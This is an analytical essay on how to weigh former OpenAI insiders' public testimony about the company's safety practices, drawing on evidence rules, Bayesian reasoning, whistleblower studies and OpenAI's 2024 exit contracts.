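# Former OpenAI insiders' public testimony as evidence about the company's safety and security

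## OpenAI's safety bodies and the people who spoke after leaving

Since 2024, some former employees and board members of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, have said publicly that it put product launches ahead of safety and guarded its models poorly. They made these statements in an open letter, before a US Senate subcommittee, in a federal courtroom and to reporters. Many of their complaints concern the nonprofit board that was supposed to oversee the company and a few internal bodies whose job was to find dangers in new AI models or prepare for more powerful ones.

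### The nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was and is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company's charter defines AGI as AI systems that act largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research and product releases. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has governed and controlled that subsidiary ever since. In practice, a small board that owed a duty to the mission, not to investors, could hire and dismiss the chief executive. But the directors did not run the company from day to day, and they depended on the chief executive to keep them informed.

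In October 2025 OpenAI's subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and replace the subsidiary's directors and took a 26 percent stake. Under an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee gained the power to halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The main witnesses had all left by the end of 2024, so they can describe the earlier company from experience but not how the new arrangement works.

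### Reviews before release

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest corporate backer, set up the Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review new models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the procedure in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one goes to the joint board before its first release or a further deployment. Staff document how they identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including, where appropriate, through adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft then runs its own review of the finished product. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was among the models sent to the joint board. This is Microsoft's account of how the process should run, and former insiders have since testified about whether the companies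 always followed it.

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, on 18 December 2023. It described the framework as a set of processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models. The framework covered areas including cybersecurity and nuclear threats. An advisory group would review safety reports and send them to the company's executives and board. The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported that the executives would then decide, and the board could reverse their decision. This arrangement has largely lasted. Stokel-Walker found in November 2026 that an internal Safety Advisory Group still assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, while the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough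 to release. So the person with the most obvious commercial reason to launch also makes the first decision on safety, and the board can check him only if its directors learn enough to do so.

### The Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams

OpenAI also had research groups working on longer-term dangers. The best known was the Superalignment team, formed in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), led it together. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing resources, which Lawfare called "not a trivial commitment" for a business whose main expense is computing power. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Later that month, the company announced the Safety and Security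 Committee, which at first looked less independent than it does now. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, would lead it.

Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which did policy work. He advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company was ready to look after increasingly powerful AI, and whether the rest of the world was ready to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. He resigned in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and the team broke up as he left. According to Brundage's *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, a sub-team of economists moved under the company's new chief economist, the remaining staff joined other teams, and some projects passed to a new group for "mission alignment".

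Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He also encouraged people to work there. The team's staff could stay at OpenAI, so the end of the team is weak evidence that all of its work ended. Rosie Campbell, a former member of the team, later made a narrower complaint in court, that she had looked for another post at OpenAI where she could do the work she cared about and had not found one.

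### The firing and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, stood in as chief executive for a few days. Employees revolted, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he got his job back four days after the firing. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, left the board. Sutskever, who had voted with them and then changed his mind, lost his seat but stayed on the staff. Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted for the removal, was still on the board in 2026. The directors gave their fullest explanation under oath, years later. By then, a law firm that reviewed the firing for the company had concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about AI safety.

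### The main witnesses

Most of the public testimony comes from nine former insiders. Two of them, Toner and the researcher William Saunders, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024). Five, including Toner, gave evidence in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, brought against the company and Altman. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned a charitable mission in order to enrich insiders, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Campbell took the stand on the same day that the jury watched parts of McCauley's deposition, which is sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jurors also heard from Toner (Fortune, 2026), and testimony from Sutskever and Murati was used against Altman (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*,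 2026). Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner criticized the company outside any formal proceeding.

| Name | Role | Dates at OpenAI | How they left | What came next | Where they spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Board member | 2021 to November 2023 | Left the board after Altman's return | Stayed in her existing job at a Georgetown University research centre | Senate, court, press |
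| Tasha McCauley | Board member | November 2018 to November 2023 | Resigned after Altman's return | Technology entrepreneur and AI educator | Court, press |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist, co-lead of Superalignment; on the board until November 2023 | 2015 to May 2024 | Resigned | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company | Court |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | 2018 to September 2024 | Resigned | Founded Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company | Court |
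| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-lead of Superalignment | 2021 to May 2024 | Resigned | Joined Anthropic, a rival AI company | Posts on X, quoted in the press |
| William Saunders | Researcher, Alignment and then Superalignment | 2021 to February 2024 | Resigned | Urged Congress to protect whistleblowers and require outside testing | Letter, Senate |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | 2022 to April 2024 | Resigned | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit | Letter, press |
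| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher, Superalignment | 2023 to April 2024 | Dismissed; OpenAI alleged a leak, and he disputes its account | Founded an investment firm | Press |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher, later on AGI Readiness | Mid-2021 to late 2024 | Resigned after her team broke up | Left to pursue AI safety work outside the company | Court |

The dates limit what each of them can know first-hand. A first-hand claim describes something the speaker saw, did or heard directly while at the company. A relayed claim comes from colleagues, the press or published documents. Saunders made both within a few minutes at the hearing transcribed in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024). He spoke of security gaps during his own three years at OpenAI, which is a first-hand claim. He then said that the leaders of the Superalignment team had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.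 He could have seen that struggle until he left in February 2024, but the leaders resigned three months later, so he must have learned of their departures, and at least some of their reasons, from outside.

Toner and McCauley's first-hand knowledge ends earlier. Both left the board about a month before OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, so neither can testify from experience about how executives applied it. They did see what Altman told the directors, which hardly anyone else on the list was in a position to see. Murati stayed the longest of the executives. O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, quoted her parting statement, in which she said she was leaving to have time and space "to do my own exploration". Campbell was the only one of the nine still at OpenAI when the AGI Readiness team disbanded.

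Press accounts get some of these dates wrong. The Mendocino Voice's report of Campbell's testimony says the company told her at the end of 2024 that both teams would close. That cannot be right for Superalignment, because Morris had reported the team's end in May and Saunders had told the Senate in September that it no longer existed. Either Campbell or the reporter treated the two closures as one.

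Accounts of Campbell's own career are similarly imprecise. A news report on the trial, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), says she joined the AGI Readiness team in 2021. She joined OpenAI that year to work on safety policies for the service through which outside developers use its models, and later moved into policy research. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* adds that she had led a team called Policy Frontiers. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, dates Leike's move to Anthropic to "early 2024", but he was at OpenAI until mid-May, and a difference of a few months can determine whether a witness was still at the company when an event happened.

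### Four kinds of claim

Leike was the first of the nine to reach a wide audience with a complaint about safety. On 17 May 2024, the day after his last day, he posted a series of messages on X. Mathew's *OpenAI leader resigns, accuses company of putting ‘shiny products’ above safety* quotes him recalling that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for his research. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point". Newspapers repeated his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which Fortune (2024) carried the same day. He also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" (computing power) for some months and had found it hard to get its research done.

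As co-head of the team, Leike knew whether it had the computing power it needed, and OpenAI's internal usage records could in principle confirm or contradict what he posted about it. His remark about shiny products is a judgement of the whole company's habits, and a colleague who had seen the same events might have judged differently. Both statements are examples of the first kind of claim that former insiders make about OpenAI, that safety work lost out to launches. So are Campbell's testimony that OpenAI had changed from a research organisation into one focused on products, and the allegations that particular models were released before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed them.

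The second kind of claim is that security was weak. Saunders told the senators that for long periods he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls, which limit the systems and files each employee can reach, and stolen its most advanced models. The worry here is theft by an insider or a foreign government. A company could be careless about theft while testing its models thoroughly, or the other way round.

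The third charge is that leaders were not candid with the board. It is the oldest of the four, because the directors made it when they announced Altman's firing. It comes mainly from people who served on the board or reported to Altman. McCauley put it most plainly in her deposition: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The charge also affects how reliable the other safeguards were, because a board that can reverse release decisions needs an honest account of them to know when to do so.

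The fourth is that OpenAI silenced its critics, mainly through exit contracts that put departing employees at risk of losing their vested equity (the share in the company's value they had already earned) if they refused to promise not to criticise the company.

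## How to weigh a claim from a former insider

Six narrow questions help more than judging the speaker's character when deciding whether a former employee's claim about OpenAI is accurate, because an honest person can be mistaken and someone with a grudge can be telling the truth. Most of these questions have a counterpart in the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), which American federal courts use to decide what a jury may hear.

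| Test | Question to ask | Counterpart in federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Personal knowledge | Did the speaker see or hear the event, or learn of it from someone else? | Rule 602 and the rule against hearsay |
| Specificity | Does the claim name a model, a date or a document that someone could check? | Rule 701, which limits opinions from ordinary witnesses |
| Independence | Would this person have made the same claim if the other witnesses had kept quiet? | No direct counterpart, though Rule 403 lets a judge exclude needless repetition |
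| Interest in the outcome | What does the speaker gain if people believe the claim? | Cross-examination about bias |
| Cost to the speaker | What did the speaker lose or risk by talking? | Rule 804(b)(3), on statements against interest |
| Exposure to penalty or questioning | Did the speaker take an oath, and could an opponent ask questions? | Rules 603 and 611 |

A person's statements can do well on one test and badly on another. Leike's posts on X do well on personal knowledge where they concern his own team's computing power, but badly on exposure, because he was not under oath and nobody could make him answer questions about them.

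### What a jury may hear

Under Rule 602, a witness may testify about something only if there is enough evidence for a jury to find that the witness has personal knowledge of it. This is a low bar, because the witness's own word can be enough. But someone who only heard another person describe an event cannot testify to the event itself, according to the drafting committee's note reprinted in *Rule 602*. Under this rule, a jury could have heard what Saunders told the Senate about access controls, but not his account of why his team's leaders resigned if he knew their reasons only from others.

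Managers who investigate complaints inside companies do not always favor firsthand accounts. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) describes an analysis of 2 million reports that employees filed between 2004 and 2017. Managers substantiated secondhand reports nearly twice as often as firsthand ones, and they tended to think that people reporting secondhand wanted to help and had already checked the story. They may have been right, but a report counted as substantiated if a manager accepted it, so the secondhand reports were not necessarily more accurate. A secondhand claim about OpenAI can still be useful if it leads to the person who saw the event.

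Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered as proof of what it asserts. Federal courts exclude it unless an exception applies, and when one person quotes another, Rule 805 requires an exception for each statement in the chain. Press investigations of OpenAI often rely on such chains. If a newspaper quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee about what her manager told her, the article contains three statements (the manager's, the employee's and the reporter's), and only the manager's has an obvious basis for being admitted.

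A court could admit the manager's words under Rule 801(d)(2), which covers statements by the opposing party. For a company, these include what employees say about matters within their jobs while they hold those jobs. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a plaintiff could therefore use what an executive told the directors about a safety review as if the company had said it. She wouldn't need this rule to show that the executive had misled the directors, because she would be offering his words to prove that he said them, not that they were true.

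Under the requirement of current employment, a statement an insider makes after leaving is not treated as the company's. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1995) accepted testimony about what a Burger King manager had said at the scene of an accident because he was managing the restaurant at the time. It contrasted this with a 1988 case in which a former bank employee's statement was inadmissible because she no longer worked at the bank when she made it. Leike had already left OpenAI when he posted his criticisms, so by this test they are his own statements and not the company's. If he had said the same things at work about his team two days earlier, a plaintiff could have offered them as OpenAI's.

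Tennessee Courts' *Rule 602*, a commentary on that state's version of the rule, notes that a party's admissions in court need not rest on first-hand knowledge. Outside court, an admission by OpenAI is some of the best evidence available, because the company holds the records and has good reason to deny a damaging charge. Its denials are less informative, because it would have reason to deny the charge even if it were true.

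Under Rule 804(b)(3), a court can admit a statement by someone who is unavailable to testify if it ran so strongly against her financial interest, or exposed her so clearly to a lawsuit or prosecution, that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it was true. An engineer's written statement that she had released a model without the required review might qualify. A statement that her boss had done it probably would not, because she would be blaming someone else.

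Former insiders who lose money or work over their claims usually lose it for speaking at all, not for confessing to anything. The reasoning behind the rule still partly applies, because a person who gives up a lot to make a claim probably believes it. But she may have misunderstood what she saw.

Records made at the time are often better evidence than anyone's memory. Rule 803(6) admits records that a business kept as a regular practice and made at or near the time of the event. Under Rule 803(7), if a company regularly recorded a certain kind of event, a lawyer can use a missing entry as evidence that the event did not happen. Such records could help test the allegation that OpenAI released models before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed them. If the board kept a regular log of its approvals, a missing approval would be stronger evidence for the allegation than most recollections,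 and an approval dated before the launch would be strong evidence against it.

Later improvements are harder to interpret because companies tighten security for many reasons, including new threats. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops lawyers from using a later safety measure to prove that earlier conduct was negligent, but a reader outside court can give one some weight.

A witness's earlier statements also matter. Until recently, a jury could treat a contradictory earlier statement as evidence of the facts only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury, for example in a deposition. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) called this exemption from the hearsay rule "very limited". In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment that removes the condition, effective 1 December 2026. A jury can now also use a contradictory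 interview or post on X as evidence of the facts, if the witness testifies and faces cross-examination about it. Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial before the change took effect.

Earlier statements can also support a witness. If a lawyer accuses her of recently inventing her story, Rule 801(d)(1)(B) lets the other side show that she told the same story earlier. The earlier statement is most useful if she made it before she had any reason to lie. An email about an employee's worries, sent while she was still on good terms with the company, is therefore better evidence than an interview she gave after falling out with it.

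### What bias does to testimony

A grudge or a financial stake does not disqualify a witness. The leading case on bias is *United States v. Abel*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1984. According to the opinion, as published by FindLaw, John Abel was tried for robbing a California savings and loan. Kurt Ehle, an accomplice who had pleaded guilty, testified against him. Abel's side called Robert Mills, who had been in prison with both men and testified that Ehle had told him of a plan to implicate Abel falsely. The prosecutor then recalled Ehle, who said that he, Mills and Abel all belonged to a secret prison organization whose members had to lie for one another. The jury convicted Abel.

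An appeals court reversed the conviction, partly because it thought the prosecutor had used Mills's gang membership to suggest that he must be lying. The Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. Abel* and held that the jury could hear about the gang as evidence of bias. It described bias as a relationship with a party that might lead a witness to "slant, unconsciously or otherwise, his testimony". Bias may come from liking, disliking or fearing the party, or from self-interest. Proof of bias was relevant because it made the jury less likely to believe the facts Mills described.

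The strength of the bias also mattered. The court said that if Mills and Abel had both belonged to the Book of the Month Club, the jury would probably have inferred nothing from it. Belonging to a gang whose members swore to commit perjury for one another was a much stronger reason for doubt.

Even so, the jury heard both Mills and Ehle, whom Mills had accused of planning to lie. Each man's bias affected how much his testimony was worth but did not bar him from testifying. The same applies to OpenAI's former insiders. A lawyer could fairly ask Leike, Sutskever and Murati about their later work for other AI companies, and a current employee who defends OpenAI about the value of her shares.

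The phrase "unconsciously or otherwise" also matters, because an unhappy departure can change how someone remembers an ambiguous meeting without making her invent one. Bias therefore probably distorts broad judgements, such as Leike's remark about shiny products, more than specific claims, such as his complaint about computing power. Similarly, Rule 701 lets an ordinary witness give an opinion in court only if it rests on what she perceived and would help the jury.

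### Putting numbers on testimony

Rule 401 counts evidence as relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 30 percent means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and is irrelevant to the claim.

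In an invented case, an outsider initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company skipped a safety review before a launch. An employee who worked on the launch then says that the review never happened. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that she would say this if it were true and a 20 percent chance if it were false, perhaps because the review took place without her knowledge. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. The outsider's initial odds were 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying them by 4 gives odds of about 1.71, or a probability of 63 percent.

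| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability that the company skipped the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0.43 | 30% |
| One witness | 4 | 1.71 | 63% |
| Two independent witnesses | 4 × 4 = 16 | 6.86 | 87% |
| One witness, and a second who repeats her account | 4 × 1.1 = 4.4 | 1.89 | 65% |
| One witness and a document | 4 × 20 = 80 | 34.3 | 97% |

The second witness raises the probability to 87 percent only if he learned about the skipped review separately. If he knows only what the first witness told him, he would probably repeat her story whether or not it was true, so his ratio is close to 1 and his testimony raises the probability by about two percentage points. The document has a ratio of 20 because a genuine internal email stating that the company had skipped the review would rarely exist if the review had taken place.

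In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann define witnesses as independent if, once the truth about the event is fixed, what one reports makes no difference to what another is likely to report. Former colleagues seldom meet this standard fully. Toner and McCauley each have their own memory of what Altman told the board, but they also discussed his conduct before voting to remove him and may have led each other to judge it more harshly. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than one account alone, but weaker than agreement between two strangers. Corroboration, meaning support from a source that does not depend on the person who made the claim, would have to come from elsewhere, such as the emails Altman sent them.

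Bovens and Hartmann also explain why agreement on something unlikely can make doubtful witnesses more believable. Suppose a company has launched ten products, and two former employees who have never spoken to each other both name the same one as the launch without a review. If they were choosing at random, they would agree only one time in ten. Specific claims therefore gain more from independent support than vague ones. Two people who both say a company "doesn't care about safety" could easily agree by chance.

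The other tests also affect the likelihood ratio. If resentment made the first witness twice as likely to make a false accusation, the chance of her making the accusation if it were false would rise from 20 to 40 percent, and her ratio would fall from 4 to 2. The probability that the accusation is true would then be 46 percent instead of 63. Her testimony would still be useful evidence unless she were equally likely to make the accusation whether it was true or false.

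A former insider's accusation can be stronger evidence if she made it at great personal risk or under threat of a perjury charge. If the risk cut the chance of her making a false accusation to 5 percent and left the chance of her making a true one at 80 percent, she would be 16 times as likely to make the accusation if it were true as if it were false. That is as strong as the combined evidence of two independent witnesses who are each four times as likely to make it if it is true. In practice, high risks also silence honest people. If they deterred half the people with true complaints and half the people with false ones, the ratio would not change. A sacrifice is strong evidence only if people with false or careless complaints are less willing to make it.

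All these figures are invented, and nobody can measure the likelihood ratio for Saunders's or Campbell's testimony. The starting probability is also debatable. An outsider who began at 10 percent would reach only 31 percent after the first witness, but would still reach 90 percent with the document. Someone who trusts OpenAI and someone who does not can therefore reasonably disagree after hearing the same witness, though good documents would bring their estimates much closer together.

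### Why the existence of critics proves little

Any company with hundreds of employees is likely to have some who criticise it unfairly. If a well-run firm had 770 employees, roughly as many as OpenAI had when its board fired Altman, and each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of wrongly accusing it of something serious, the chance of at least one wrongful accusation would be about 98 percent (1 − 0.995^770). The average number would be about four.

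The mere existence of a critic is therefore almost no evidence that a firm is badly run. If a well-run firm has a 98 percent chance of having at least one critic, the likelihood ratio is only 1 divided by 0.98, or about 1.02, even if a badly run firm is certain to have one. An outsider who saw a 30 percent chance that the firm was badly run would raise that estimate to 30.4 percent.

The number of critics is stronger evidence. In the same well-run firm, the chance of nine or more wrongful complaints is only about 2 percent. But this figure doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's nine main witnesses. It holds only if people make their mistakes independently, and a rumour or a persuasive manager can lead a whole team to the same wrong conclusion. It also counts only the people employed on a single day, and far more may work at the firm over several years.

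Seniority matters partly because a firm has few senior people, so few wrong complaints should come from them. If the imaginary firm has ten directors and top executives, there is about a 5 percent chance that at least one complains wrongly and about a 0.1 percent chance that two or more do. But people at the top also compete for control of the company, which might make them more likely than other staff to accuse one another unfairly. Their knowledge of the company is therefore a better reason to listen to them than their small number.

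Detail is the most useful of the three because other people can check it. If a critic names the model, the date and the meeting, a record or a colleague can prove her wrong, so someone who is guessing has reason to stay vague.

If employees risk a lot by speaking out, even a badly run company may have few public critics, so the silence of other employees is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The public also does not hear from a random sample of those who do speak, because reporters look for people with a story and lawyers call the witnesses who help their side.

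### What studies of whistleblowers have found

Most research on whistleblowers concerns financial fraud, where a settlement, an official penalty or a correction to the accounts eventually helps show who was right. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 shareholder class actions filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept cases against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped those that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. Further screening left 216 alleged frauds. They searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first brought the alleged fraud to light.

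Dyck and colleagues found that employees detected 17 percent of the frauds that companies' own governance had not brought out, the largest share of any group. The media and industry regulators detected 13 percent each, auditors about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of American financial markets, 7 percent. Some famous whistleblowers were not counted because someone else had detected the fraud first. Sherron Watkins became known as the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal. An insider who speaks after a story has broken can still add facts, but part of the insider's account may come from the press.

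Most of the employees seem to have suffered for speaking. Among those whose names became public, 82 percent alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Many hid their identities, though the manuscript puts the share at 45 percent in one place and 37 percent in another. In a later summary with the same title, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) concluded that employees "seem to lose outright from whistleblowing", except where they could claim a reward. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, a systematic review by Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025), likewise noted that studies often link the aftermath to significant harm to both the whistleblower and the organisation.

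The harm employees risk by speaking out is a reason to take them seriously, but it does not rule out revenge as a motive. Dyck and colleagues found wrongful-dismissal lawsuits in 29 percent of the cases with a named employee. They could not tell whether companies had fired these people for raising the problem internally, or whether the people had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. The order of events can sometimes settle this. If an employee wrote down her concern before the company acted against her, revenge is a poor explanation for it.

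The study also gives some reason not to dismiss witnesses who stand to gain. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. This makes rewards much more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds there, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare also had a smaller share of frivolous suits than other industries, whereas the share should have been larger if the prospect of money had encouraged people to make things up.

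The sample included only 27 employee whistleblowers, so the percentages about them are imprecise. The larger problem is that Dyck and colleagues deliberately removed weak cases, so their figures show who exposes serious frauds but not how often employees' accusations are wrong.

*Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) examined 218 cases from 1989 to 2004 in which employees had accused companies of financial misconduct. The cases came from press reports and from complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that handles retaliation complaints from corporate whistleblowers. On average, a company's share price fell 2.8 percent relative to the market in the five days around the allegation. The average fall was 7.3 percent when the employee alleged that managers had manipulated earnings.

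Bowen and colleagues also found that both groups of accused companies later performed worse than similar companies. Only the group whose allegations had reached the press also restated its accounts more often and faced more shareholder lawsuits. Publicity might have caused some of the lawsuits, so the restatements are better evidence that the employees had noticed a real problem. Reporters may already have filtered out the weakest allegations. For OpenAI, this suggests giving more weight to allegations that a reporter checked against documents than to those a reporter merely repeated.

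The accused companies were also more likely than others to be large, growing and well regarded before the accusations. Whistleblowing was more common at companies with weaker governance, too. A successful, fast-growing company should therefore expect more accusations than a small, obscure one, even if it behaves no worse.

Regulators seem to find whistleblowers useful. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) examined cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice brought over misleading financial reports. A summary by the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck gives the sample as 1,133 companies that faced enforcement between 1978 and 2012, of which 145 had at least one whistleblower. Cases with a whistleblower tended to end in heavier penalties, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as the number of executives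 involved. But the version published in 2018, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, states that the study did not examine allegations that led to no enforcement action. The results therefore show that whistleblowers can strengthen a good case, but they don't measure how many whistleblowers have a good case.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies differ) in the use of the reporting system went with 3.8 percent fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1 percent less in legal settlements. Stubben and Welch's earlier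 summary of the research, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), concluded that more internal reports do not necessarily mean more problems, and may mean that managers are trying to deal with problems early.

The correlation between more internal reports and fewer lawsuits might exist because well-managed companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Still, a count of internal complaints at OpenAI would be hard to interpret without knowing what managers did about them. A low count would not be reassuring by itself. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* quotes Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with rapid growth, weaker governance or weaker internal controls were less likely to use their reporting systems actively.

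Newer figures come from companies' reporting hotlines. TechTarget's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) covers 2.15 million reports to 4,077 organisations in 2024, and puts the share that investigators substantiated at 46 percent, a record. This share is a poor starting probability for an insider's claim, because the employer usually decides whether a report is substantiated, and many reports concern everyday workplace behaviour, which has little to do with whether a laboratory tested an AI model properly.

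Complaints about retaliation succeed much less often. Organisations substantiated a low share of them in 2024, and the *Whistleblowing Statistics Benchmark Report* from NAVEX, which runs whistleblowing hotlines, found that this share fell in 2025 while retaliation reports became more common. Between 2006 and 2016, the US regulator OSHA dismissed 66 percent of the retaliation complaints that employees brought under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud. Only 20 percent ended well for the employee.

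Some of those complaints were surely unfounded, but a retaliation case is about whether the employer punished someone for speaking up. An employee can lose such a case even if the original accusation was correct, so a former insider's loss in a retaliation case against OpenAI would not show that the underlying safety complaint was false.

### Where the comparison with fraud breaks down

OpenAI's former insiders mostly describe conduct that may have broken no law. OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft and created the Preparedness Framework itself. If it skipped one of its own reviews, it may have broken a promise without committing an offence. No regulator would then have a duty to find out, and companies don't have to correct a false safety record as they do false accounts, so claims about AI safety often have no official outcome. Outcomes are imperfect even in the fraud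 studies, since most of the companies that Dyck and colleagues studied settled without admitting anything.

Under the False Claims Act, an employee can earn millions by exposing fraud against the government, while a researcher who reports that her company tested a model too hastily can expect no comparable reward. She therefore has less reason to exaggerate, but also less reason to come forward. She may still be motivated by ambition, loyalty to former colleagues or a strong belief that AI is dangerous, and the fraud studies provide little evidence about how those motives affect accuracy.

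Many complaints about OpenAI combine a factual claim with a judgment about what is acceptable. "The company gave its testers a week" is a factual claim that a calendar or an email could confirm. "A week was too short" depends on how much risk is acceptable, and two experts who agree on every date could still disagree about it. More witnesses can make the first statement more probable, but their reasons matter more than their number when assessing the second.

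Later events may not show whether a former insider's claim is true. False financial accounts tend to be discovered when a company runs out of money. But a company can release an AI model without the promised review and see no harm, because the model was safe anyway or because users never found the dangerous capability. The absence of an accident is weak evidence that the review took place, and the company's records from the weeks before the launch would be much better evidence.

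## The exit contracts and the June 2024 right-to-warn letter

The complaint that OpenAI silenced departing staff is one of the few by former employees that outsiders can check against the company's own records. A reporter obtained the exit contracts in May 2024, and OpenAI quickly admitted that they contained the disputed terms. The contracts also affect how to read every other complaint, because they partly determined who could speak.

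### How the contracts worked

OpenAI employees often receive most of their expected pay as equity, which becomes theirs in stages. The shares are not publicly traded, so current and former staff can usually sell only when OpenAI arranges a sale, called a tender offer. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article for the news site Vox, Piper (2024) revealed what the company demanded of people who left. Five days later, she described the procedure in a follow-up based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

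A departing employee received a separation letter stating that she had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep her vested equity. Someone who signs a release of claims normally gives up only the right to sue. This one also forbade her to criticise OpenAI for the rest of her life and required her to keep the agreement secret, so she could not explain her silence without breaking the contract. She received nothing in return beyond the equity she had already earned.

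*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, quotes some clauses from the exit contracts. Signers had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", and were liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke their promises. This liability had no upper limit, so in principle one critical blog post could have cost a signer more than they owned.

The company often pressed for a quick answer. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another employee refused to sign and got legal advice. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his equity but had no obvious way to sell it.

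The leaked papers carried the signatures of four executives.

| Document | Signed by | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | The employee must sign the release within 60 days to keep vested equity |
| Release agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Lifelong non-disparagement and secrecy, in exchange for equity already vested |
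| Incorporation documents of the company that holds employees' equity, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | OpenAI may cancel a former employee's vested equity and decide who can sell |

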